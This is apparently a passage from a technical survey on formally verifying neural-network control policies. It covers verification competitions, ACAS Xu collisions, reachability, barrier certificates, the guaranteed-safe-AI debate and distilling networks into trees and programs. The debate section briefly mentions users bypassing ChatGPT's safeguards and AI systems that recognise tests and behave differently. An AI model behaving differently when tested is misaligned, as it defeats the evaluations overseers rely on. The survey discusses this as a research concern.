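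Seven tools took part in the 2025 evaluation, on 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended track. Each task, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits within one benchmark add up to at most six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores nothing. The organisers often don't know the right answer, so when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to supply an input that causes it.

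α,β-CROWN came first, with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points in the regular track, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. All three use bounds together with some form of splitting. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
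| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |

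Results on ACAS Xu show how much the tools have improved. Verification originally took between seconds and days per property, and some runs did not finish. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of about 2,700 instances in the regular track, or about 95%. Small networks inflate this figure, because 1,080 of the instances concern two sentence classifiers that each have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. All the instances α,β-CROWN left open involve image classifiers.

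A network's parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for VGGNet16, the largest network, but some of those properties allow only one pixel to change. The CIFAR-100 networks are far smaller, but their benchmark leaves out images that a basic bound-propagation method can verify, so the 64.5% applies only to the harder cases.

A network can become harder to verify even if the function it computes stays the same. One benchmark in the extended track includes networks that a program has rewritten so that more of their ReLUs can switch on or off, without changing the function. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 77.7% of the instances and another tool, nnenum, settled 10.9%. The original networks include ACAS Xu, on which both tools have a perfect score.

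The results also show what experts can achieve with their own tools, and ordinary users may not do as well. Teams can tune their settings for each benchmark and propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks, among others. Kaulen and colleagues list less tuning as an idea for future competitions.

### Choosing among trained policies

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used a verifier to compare policies that looked equally good in training. They trained 780 policies to steer a TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled robot, to a target without a map. They trained 260 with each of three reinforcement-learning algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO). Each policy reached the target in at least 96% of its training runs.

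Each policy is a network with 32 ReLUs. Its nine inputs are seven distance readings from laser sensors spaced 30 degrees apart, plus the angle and distance to the target. It chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The query for forward collisions covers inputs where the middle reading is so short that a forward step would hit the obstacle, but the other readings are long enough for the robot to turn safely. The forbidden output is "forward". Two similar queries cover obstacles slightly to the left or right.

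The verifier usually resolved these queries within seconds. Of the 780 policies, 752 failed at least one query. Every DDQN policy failed, as did 256 of the Reinforce policies and 236 of the PPO policies.

Amir and colleagues also searched for counterexamples with gradient attacks, which repeatedly adjust an input to make a bad output more likely. The attacks found 1,421 violations of the collision properties, missing a third of the 2,126 that the verifier found.

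A policy fails if even one combination of readings leads to a bad decision, however rare that combination is, so the high failure rate doesn't mean that the robots constantly hit things. But policies that the verifier had flagged also misbehaved on the physical robot.

Three further properties required that the robot not keep turning on the spot for ever. Because the robot turns by 30 degrees, which is also the spacing between its sensors, each turn moves six of the seven readings along by one place and adds one new reading. Amir and colleagues used this to link copies of the network, one for each step. Queries about two steps usually took minutes, but queries about a full circle of twelve steps usually took hours. Nearly three in ten of the twelve-step queries reached the 12-hour limit, although the twelve copies have only 384 ReLUs in total.

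Only two policies, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. To choose between them, Amir and colleagues used the verifier to find how far away an obstacle had to be before each policy would move forward. One policy needed twice as much distance as the other, so it was more likely to take long detours or miss targets near obstacles.

They also checked policies at several stages of training. Some satisfied a property at one stage and violated it later, most often with DDQN.

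### Mapping every unsafe input

Some tools try to find every input in X that leads to a forbidden output, because a single counterexample doesn't show whether a policy fails at one isolated point or across a large region. For the braking network, the full set might show that all violations occur above 25 m/s. An engineer could then collect more training data at those speeds or lower the car's speed limit.

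Marzari and colleagues point out that computing this set exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Counting solutions is generally harder than finding out whether one exists. In practice, the unsafe region can also break into so many small pieces that a list of them exhausts the computer's memory.

Approximate methods are much faster. In one comparison on a collision-avoidance network called VCAS, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. Three approximate methods each found slightly more than 90% of the unsafe region:

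- PREMAP, which uses bound propagation, took 12.8 seconds and had no error.
- ε-ProVe, which adds random sampling, took 0.65 seconds and had an error of 0.02%.
- RF-ProVe, which also uses sampling, took 0.3 seconds and had an error of 0.06%.

Harder tasks take longer. On a task where an aircraft must rejoin a formation, PREMAP found 78.7% of the unsafe region in 656 seconds, and RF-ProVe found 90.1% in 66 seconds.

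These maps help locate a policy's weaknesses, but they do not show where it is safe. If a map covers 90% of the unsafe region, the other 10% lies somewhere in the unmarked area.

### How "proved" can mislead

A verifier may report that a property is proved when it is false, or prove a true property that hardly matters.

Rounding can lead to false proofs. Proofs usually concern real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can affect the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors may add the same numbers in different orders and so get different results.

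Kaulen and colleagues encountered this problem at the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched systematically for inputs that expose rounding errors. They found adversarial inputs that a complete verifier had ruled out.

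Even if a verifier allows for its own rounding errors, its bounds on a network's exact mathematical output may not cover what the deployed network computes, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

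Those networks were designed to deceive, and an ordinary policy is less likely to depend on rounding. A wide margin also helps. In the small example, the true maximum is 1 and the limit to be proved is 1.5, so an error in the seventh decimal place makes no difference. Anyone relying on a proof should ask how large its margin is and whether the verifier analysed the number format the deployed system uses.

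Verifiers can also have bugs. One benchmark from 2025 consists of 50 instances with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof is wrong. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA, another verifier, reported 18. The strict scoring awarded points for these false proofs, and only the scoring with the tolerance penalised them. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in all 50, though its own team had proposed the benchmark.

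On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29, so the two tools must conflict on at least 19 instances. NNV ranked first under the strict scoring, but with the tolerance it received 19 penalties and a score of zero. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain some of the errors.

With the tolerance, the regular track had 495 wrong or unsupported answers. SobolBox, which relies on sampling and is not claimed to be sound, produced 437. α,β-CROWN and nnenum had none. Running two independent verifiers is therefore a sensible precaution, though both might make the same mistake. It would be better if verifiers output proofs that a small separate program could check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

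A correct proof may cover too small a region. In the MetaRoom benchmark, an image classifier for indoor robots has to give the same answer when the camera moves slightly. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN settled at least 99 of the 100 instances, but the movements are as small as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees, much less than a moving robot's camera shakes.

Tools can check larger regions when the network has few inputs. The benchmark on safety certificates covers the entire bounded state space of nine control tasks, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances. For policies that use camera images, a second network can generate the image from a few numbers and pass it to the policy. Another benchmark does this for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has four inputs, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the scene, and six of the seven tools settled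 all 60 instances. Such a proof covers every image the generator can produce, but a real camera may produce others.

### Transformers and vision-language-action models

A verifier can split a ReLU into two cases, and the ReLU is exactly linear in each. Transformers also use softmax, which is built from exponentials, and multiply computed values together. Both operations are curved, so linear bounds can only approximate them, however often the verifier splits. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support transformers, but their bounds are often looser than for ReLU networks.

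The vision transformers in the 2025 competition had two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The α,β-CROWN team had deliberately made them small and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The task was to prove that changing each colour value by at most 1/255 does not change the classification. The team had first removed images that were easy to verify or for which an attack found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN verified 125 of the remaining 200 images, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67, and nobody found a counterexample.

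If a policy remembers earlier observations, the set X must describe the histories or internal memory states that could occur, as well as the current sensor readings. Marzari and colleagues explain that existing methods for recurrent networks may include memory states that the policy could never reach, which leads to false alarms. They describe verifying transformer policies as an open problem because of softmax and because the input is a history of varying length.

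Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, combine all of these difficulties. They usually have billions of parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as the transformers in the competition. A VNN-COMP tutorial in January 2026 named these models as a reason to work on verification, but none of the 25 benchmarks from 2025 includes one. Like many policies that work from images, these models also lack a full specification to check them against.

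## Proving what a policy does over time

Property 3, one of the ACAS Xu properties in the previous section, requires the network to order a turn when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. In the region it covers, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in under a second. The sharpest turn available, 3 degrees per second, moves an aircraft about 22 feet sideways in that time. A verifier can prove that the network satisfies the property, but if both aircraft are at the same altitude, they will pass dangerously close whatever the network does, because only an earlier decision could have kept them apart.

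Small errors can also build up over a run, as they did when the car braked slightly too gently. Even if each decision has been shown to be safe, someone must still prove that safe decisions produce a safe run. For the car's hand-written rule, that proof came from the physics of braking.

A closed-loop proof covers a policy's decisions together with their consequences. Besides the policy and the specification, it needs an environment model, a set of starting states and usually a time horizon (the length of run the proof covers).

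### Following every run at once

A simulation follows one run from one starting state. Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states, large enough to contain every possible run:

1. Take the set of starting states.
2. Compute limits on the actions the policy can choose anywhere in this set, for example by bound propagation.
3. Push the states and actions through the environment model. The result is a set that contains every state the system could be in at the next decision.
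4. Check that neither this set nor the states in between overlap with the unsafe states.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set until the horizon.

The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones. If they contain no unsafe states, the property is proved. If they do contain some, the policy may really violate the property, or the computed sets may just be too imprecise.

The excess can grow quickly. In one simple system, the state is a single number x that changes at each step to x' = x + u, and the policy chooses u = −0.5x. Each step halves x, so if x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

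Step 2 correctly finds that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If step 3 then adds the intervals for x and u, the new limits are ±1.5, because the sum allows x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, even though the policy never chooses a positive u when x is positive. Each further round multiplies the limits by 1.5 again. After ten rounds they are ±57.7, which makes a system that settles down look as if it could diverge.

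The remedy is to keep u as a formula in x. Then x + u = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, and the computed interval halves at each step, as it should. For a neural network the formula is only approximate. If bound propagation shows that u always stays within 0.01 of −0.5x, each step halves the limit on x and adds 0.01. After ten steps the limits are about ±0.021, which is wider than the true range but tight enough for most purposes.

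With several state variables, the tool also has to track how they depend on each other. Suppose each step rotates a square by 45 degrees about its centre. The square stays the same size, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. If the tool draws such a box after every step and then rotates the box, the box after ten steps is 32 times as wide as the original square. If the tool instead writes both coordinates as linear functions of the starting state, it doesn't need a new box at each step, and the set keeps its true size.

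Linear functions cannot accurately describe the curved sets that nonlinear dynamics produce. Many tools therefore use Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. Splitting the starting set into small pieces also helps, but ten pieces per variable means a trillion pieces for a system with twelve variables.

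### What the tools can prove

An annual competition, now in its eighth year, shows how far these methods reach. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) fared on twelve systems that neural networks control. The networks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and twelve inputs. These are some of the results:

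| System | State variables | Time covered | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by all four tools |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proved |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by two tools |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Violated |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Open |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Open |

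Together, the tools proved or refuted the specifications of ten systems. For one system, which advises pilots on avoiding other aircraft, they did so only when the pilot's way of responding was fixed in advance.

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The quadrotor has twelve, yet CORA proved its specification in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes and cut the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each starting range to a hundredth of its width. The two open systems, the pole and the docking spacecraft, have only four variables each. The pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis goes through 500 rounds in which error can accumulate, and CORA managed a proof only for starting ranges 40% as wide as required. For the docking spacecraft, CORA's computed sets grew explosively even though simulated dockings looked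 stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the trouble with this system to its specification, which limits speed by a curved function of position.

How a network was trained can matter more for verification than its size. The obstacle-avoiding robot has two controllers of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way on single points and the other on whole sets of states at a time. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds and the ordinary one in 412 seconds. JuliaReach could not verify the ordinary one.

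The organisers used the same twelve systems in 2025, and the verdicts have barely changed since. The main progress was in speed, with JuliaReach cutting one proof from 40 minutes to 14.

The cruise-control result is narrower than the phrase "verified cruise control" suggests. One car follows another at a distance of 79 to 100 metres. The rear car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s and the front car at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The front car then brakes, with a commanded deceleration of 2 m/s². A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the rear car's acceleration ten times a second, based on the speeds, the distance and the driver's settings. For five seconds, the distance between the cars must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, or 52 metres in total at 30 m/s.

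All four tools proved this in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. But the theorem covers only the five seconds, and when they end the front car is still going at about 23 m/s and would need about 11 more seconds to stop. The theorem also does not apply if the front car brakes harder or the rear car starts at 29 m/s.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

Engineers built the ACAS Xu networks to replace a lookup table about a thousand times as large. Most work on the networks has verified them one decision at a time, but Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether they prevent collisions.

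Bak and Tran made the task as easy as they could for the system. They assumed that its sensors are perfect and that the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies straight at constant speed. Both aircraft start outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, and the networks choose a turn once a second. A run is unsafe if the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

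Their method avoids analysing the networks' weights. It rounds the state to a grid before each decision, so that each network only ever sees finitely many inputs, and the verifier can simply run it on the ones that matter. It also works backwards from collisions instead of forwards from starting states:

1. Divide all collision states into small cells, by position, speeds, heading and last advisory. The first attempt used 1,267,200 cells.
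2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for the last advisory to bring them there.
3. Run the networks on every grid point in that earlier set, and keep only the points where they really issue that advisory.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the points that are left. If none are left, no run leads to this collision. If the aircraft turn out to be more than 60,760 feet apart, the method has found a complete run from a legitimate start to a collision.

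Because the rounding changes the system slightly, Bak and Tran replayed each run that ended in a collision on the original networks. If the aircraft no longer collided, they halved the grid spacing and tried again. They proved that this process always ends, either with a proof that the rounded system is safe or with a collision in the original one.

Finding a collision usually took less than a minute, and the collisions were real. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, which starts turning as soon as the intruder comes into range but is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix that. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system orders a turn that takes it back in. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory flips from a weak left turn to a strong right one a few seconds before the end. At that moment the angle to the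 intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the direction is the same, and Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision.

These results don't contradict the earlier proofs. Property 3 requires a turn but doesn't specify which one, and in the second collision the turn itself was the problem. A network could satisfy all ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote and still steer aircraft into a collision. A list of proved properties is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe unless there is also an argument that the properties together prevent the accident.

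Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations of aircraft at equal altitude, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. The system's own aircraft flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of these collisions, so the simulations missed collisions such as the one the backward search found at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, another 150 million simulations produced only about seven collisions.

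The search also proved that the rounded system has no collisions if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and used 3.7 million cells. It applies to the rounded system, not the original, so an engineer who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The method works for a network of any size because it only needs to run the network. But the state must have few variables, because the number of grid points multiplies with each one.

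### Proofs without a time limit

Five seconds of cruise control is a short trip. The braking car's hand-written rule is safe for trips of any length because of its margin m = d − v²/(2b), which is an example of a barrier function. A function B of the state proves that a system is safe for ever if it meets three conditions:

- B is zero or more in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
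- If B is zero or more now, it is still zero or more after the next step.

The system starts on the safe side of zero and no step takes it across, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In continuous time, a condition on the rate of change replaces the third condition. A common version requires dB/dt ≥ −αB throughout the region under study, for some positive constant α. B may then fall, but the limit on how fast it can fall tightens as it approaches zero.

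A Lyapunov function proves that a system converges to a target state. It is zero at that state and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step. For x' = x + u with u = −0.5x, the function V(x) = |x| works because each step halves it. This proof covers all future steps, whereas reachability analysis needs a new computation for each one. The halving also means that x stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there, so 1 − |x| is a barrier function.

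For more complicated systems, people rarely find such a function by hand, but they can train a network to be one. In the example, a network with two ReLUs is enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In general, the training program samples many states, penalises the network wherever a condition fails, and adds the counterexamples a verifier finds to the training samples. The training needs no guarantee, because the verifier checks the finished function over the whole region.

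This check again covers a single step and determines whether V after the step can ever be as large as V before it. Chaining together the policy, the environment model and V gives one larger network, and the verifiers from the previous section can handle this question about its inputs and outputs. In the example, V changes by −0.5x for positive x and 0.5x for negative x, so it always decreases except at zero.

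Near the target, V decreases so little that approximate bounds are too coarse to confirm it. If the bounds are off by 0.001, the verifier cannot show that V decreases when x is within 0.002 of zero. Researchers usually leave out a small area around the target and prove only that the system reaches that area. They also have to make sure that no run leaves the region they checked, because the proof doesn't apply outside it.

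Marzari and colleagues cite two recent examples of such work. Yang and colleagues (2024) trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions and checked them with α,β-CROWN, for systems such as a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Hu and colleagues (2025) extended bound propagation to a network's derivatives, which the continuous-time condition for barrier functions requires. The safety certificates that α,β-CROWN settled in the 2025 verification competition have at most six inputs, whereas the quadrotor has twelve state variables. A proof for all time must cover every state a run might visit, usually a much larger region than the starting sets in reachability benchmarks.

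If training fails to produce a valid function, that doesn't show the policy is unsafe, because a valid function might still exist. Marzari and colleagues conclude that the approach moves the burden of verification to the certificate without removing it.

### Probabilities in place of guarantees

When chance plays a large part, it may be impossible to prove that a system is always safe, because some unlucky sequence of events leads to failure. Probabilistic model checking instead computes the probability of failure. The model lists the possible states and, for each action in each state, the probability of each next state. A fixed policy determines the probability of moving from one state to another, so the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state can be found by solving a system of linear equations.

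Suppose a robot keeps trying to dock with its charger until it either succeeds or damages the charger. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, leaves the robot where it was with probability 0.09, and damages the charger with probability 0.01. If p is the chance of eventual damage, then p = 0.01 + 0.09p, so p is about 1.1%. This result covers any number of attempts and has no sampling error.

The same method works for specifications in temporal logic. The checker turns the formula into a small state machine that tracks how much of the requirement a run has met so far, then analyses every combination of machine state and system state. Marzari and colleagues warn that this combined model can be exponentially larger than the original system. A continuous state space makes the analysis harder still, because it first has to be divided into finitely many cells.

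The result is also only as accurate as the probabilities used as inputs, and solving the equations does not reveal errors in those inputs. If the chance of damage per attempt is really 0.02, and success is correspondingly less likely, the answer doubles to 2.2%.

### How far the environment model can be trusted

Every proof in this section depends on an environment model, and small differences between models can reverse the result. One of the competition's systems is a pendulum that must swing into a target range within half a second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it does, for a controller that updates its force every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that acts continuously, and under that assumption it found a run in which the same pendulum, controlled by the same network, misses the target.

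Most of the competition's models also have no disturbances. The main exception is a small vehicle whose acceleration can be off by up to 0.0001, far less than a gust of wind or a patch of ice would cause. A model can allow for larger disturbances. If a disturbance of up to 0.1 can push x either way at every step of the earlier example, the limit on x halves and then grows by 0.1 each time, so it never falls below 0.2. A proof with this wider model covers more real conditions, but it can no longer show that x gets close to zero. If the disturbance is too large, it may be impossible to prove anything useful.

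A counterexample is less sensitive to idealised assumptions than a proof is. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors and instant manoeuvres, so bad luck or poor equipment can't explain the collisions they found. The same assumptions weaken their safety result for fast aircraft, because real sensors and pilots might not meet them.

The problem is worst for policies that work from camera images, because the model would have to describe how every possible scene looks to the camera. Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between models and reality as an open problem. They ask whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the closed loop, or to a set of environments that might include the real one.

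### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof from robots and vehicles to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a powerful AI system come with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that others can audit. This is the closed-loop scheme from the start of this section with a far larger environment. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should, where feasible, err on the side of caution. A range of world models can also be used, to reflect uncertainty about which one is right.

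Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Testing also relies on the system facing similar inputs later, which may not happen with a system that changes the world it operates in, or with one that can recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

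The bridge example supports the use of models, but it less clearly supports proof, because engineers allow for errors in their models with generous safety margins rather than proving that a bridge will stand.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, bases much of his criticism on this difference. He argues that proofs are about symbols, while engineers who model physical systems get estimates. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. A verification tool checked that its onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but this did not show that the rover would land. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

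Dickson's second argument is about complexity. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a verifier could limit the risk from machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson replies that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating the virus inside a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed initial measurements. A Google research team spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

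He also thinks that advanced AI might help to build better models, but that it would have to be superhuman to make a large difference, and by then the danger would already be here. He adds that even a correct proof about a machine doesn't show that a particular physical machine matches the one the proof describes. Someone would have to inspect the hardware, and keep inspecting it. Users of a chatbot that runs on a company's servers have no way to check.

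One respondent to Dickson's post argues that he attacks a stronger claim than the one defenders make. Nobody needs to simulate a human body to show that a synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens, or that a computer refuses every login without the right credentials. Other defenders add that engineers would design new systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones, and that AI is making proofs much easier to write.

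This is a good reply for properties that concern the machine itself. A list of forbidden sequences is finite, and whether the synthesiser accepts one of them depends on its software and valves. But the narrower property guarantees less, since a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass. Sceptics have made the same point about software. One can prove that a program behaves as intended, but proving that it never harms anything else would require describing everything else, including unknown bugs in other people's servers.

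Dickson's argument overlooks something too, because he takes the goal to be a failure rate of zero, while Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a limit on the probability of harm. Such a limit is a more realistic goal, but it doesn't answer his main objection, because a probability computed from a wrong model is wrong.

The two sides disagree less than it might seem about most of the policies in this section. The physics of a braking car is well understood, and an engineer can measure the model's error and leave a margin for it. Dickson himself expects proofs about simplified models to make cars and drones safer. The dispute is about systems whose harmful effects depend on how human bodies, minds or societies respond, and nobody has a comparably good model of those responses.

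The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice has since moved away from physical systems. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, set up the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said the programme had cancelled the selection for TA2, one of its main parts. The programme also widened its work on tools from the control of physical systems to mathematical assurance in general, including the verification of software and hardware. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on tools and cybersecurity, and Dalrymple has become a technical adviser. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified results.

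ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of AI, not to any difficulty with world models. Still, the change moves the programme to a field where Dickson's objections are much weaker, because software's environment consists largely of other software, which people can describe exactly. Some critics welcome this kind of work. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that the biological models in some proposals would take something like a thousand years of progress, but broadly supports using AI to write verified software. The speaker cautions that verified software does not replace work on the safety of the AI systems themselves.

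## Building or converting policies so that they can be proved correct

Some defenders of guaranteed safe AI replied to Dickson that engineers could design new systems to be easy to verify. People have tried this with policies by copying a trained network into a simpler form, training the network to be easier to verify, dividing a task among skills that each have their own guarantee, or keeping the skills as ordinary code. A more speculative idea is to leave the network unchanged and use an understanding of its internal mechanism to shorten the proof.

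### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree picks an action through a series of comparisons, such as whether the speed is above 15 m/s. Every path through the tree ends in a leaf, which holds the action. If each comparison involves only one quantity, the states that lead to a given leaf form a box, such as speeds from 15 to 20 m/s with gaps of at least 43 m.

Boxes make the braking example easy to verify. The hand-written rule requires a larger gap at higher speeds, so for each leaf that doesn't brake fully, the verifier only has to compute the gap required at the highest speed in the box and check that the box contains no smaller gap. A tree with a thousand leaves needs at most a thousand such checks.

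The tree is a cruder policy because the rule's boundary is a curve, which a tree can only approximate in steps. If the tree treats all speeds from 15 to 20 m/s alike, it can allow acceleration only from a gap of 42.81 m, the gap needed at 20 m/s. At 15 m/s, 24.61 m is enough, so the car brakes up to 18 m too early. Splitting the range at 17.5 m/s reduces the largest excess to about 10 m but makes the tree bigger.

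Good trees are hard to train directly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore use a trained network as a teacher. Their algorithm, VIPER, also needs an estimate of the future reward that each action would bring in each state. It works as follows:

1. Let the network control the system, and record each state together with the network's action.
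2. Draw training examples from these records, favouring states where the wrong action would cost the most reward.
3. Train a tree on the examples.
4. Let the tree control the system, record the states it reaches, and look up what the network would have done in each. Add these to the records and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

Step 4 deals with the unfamiliar states that small errors lead to in imitation learning. Step 2 is included because agreement with the teacher is a poor measure of how well a copy performs. In an example by Bastani and colleagues, the best policy walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect its reward. A copy that always walks left agrees with this policy everywhere except at the turn but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but finds a slightly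 smaller reward at the other end.

On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. DAgger, an older method that ignores how serious each mistake is, needed 7,967 nodes. The tree takes positions and speeds as inputs, while the network worked from the screen image, so a proof about the tree does not cover finding the ball in the image.

Bastani and colleagues had no environment model for Atari Pong, so they checked correctness in a simpler game, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle. A decision tree with 31 nodes played it perfectly in 50 test games. The ball's motion and the tree's actions both follow linear formulas within each region of states, so they could check the tree with an SMT solver. The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss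 it.

They could see which action was wrong and fixed it by adding one node to the tree, much as a programmer would correct code. Such repairs are rarely possible with a network's weights. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also fixed the problem. With either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

The original network did not make this mistake. It may have made others, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing. The proof covers only the tree, so the robot has to run the tree, even if the network scores slightly better.

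A copy also tends to share its teacher's defects. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, a tree with three nodes scored perfectly, but neither the tree nor the network it copied made the system settle at the target. Bastani and colleagues had to switch to a different teacher, a classical controller computed from a model of the cart. They could then prove, for a polynomial approximation of the physics, that the system settles under the new tree if each of the four state variables starts within 0.03 of its target.

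Trees get much larger on harder tasks. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189. Bastani and colleagues report no proof about this tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also points out that people cannot follow the computations of a tree that size by hand. Smaller trees may be possible, because *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER does not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

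### Copying a network into a short program

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, copy a network into a program that may be only one line long. In their main example, a network balances a pendulum that starts within 20 degrees of upright and must never reach 90 degrees. They fix the form of the program in advance, as

force = θ₁ × angle + θ₂ × angular speed,

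and search for the two numbers. The search starts at zero and makes small random changes. It moves towards values that bring the program's actions closer to the network's, with a heavy penalty for any unsafe state. It ended with −12.05 and −5.87, so the program pushes against the lean and against the direction of fall.

A solver then looks for a barrier function, which would prove that the program keeps the pendulum upright forever. If the solver fails, the method uses counterexamples to keep searching for a program until a proof succeeds. VIPER, by contrast, verifies the tree only after it is finished.

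A one-line program can replace a network here because Zhu and colleagues need it only to keep the system safe. Such a simple program may still perform badly. They cite experiments in which a robot with a linear policy could stand up but could not learn to walk efficiently. They keep the network in control and let the program take over only when the network is about to take the system out of the region proved safe. The combination has an overhead of no more than a few percent compared with the unprotected network, but this figure does not measure how well the program would perform alone.

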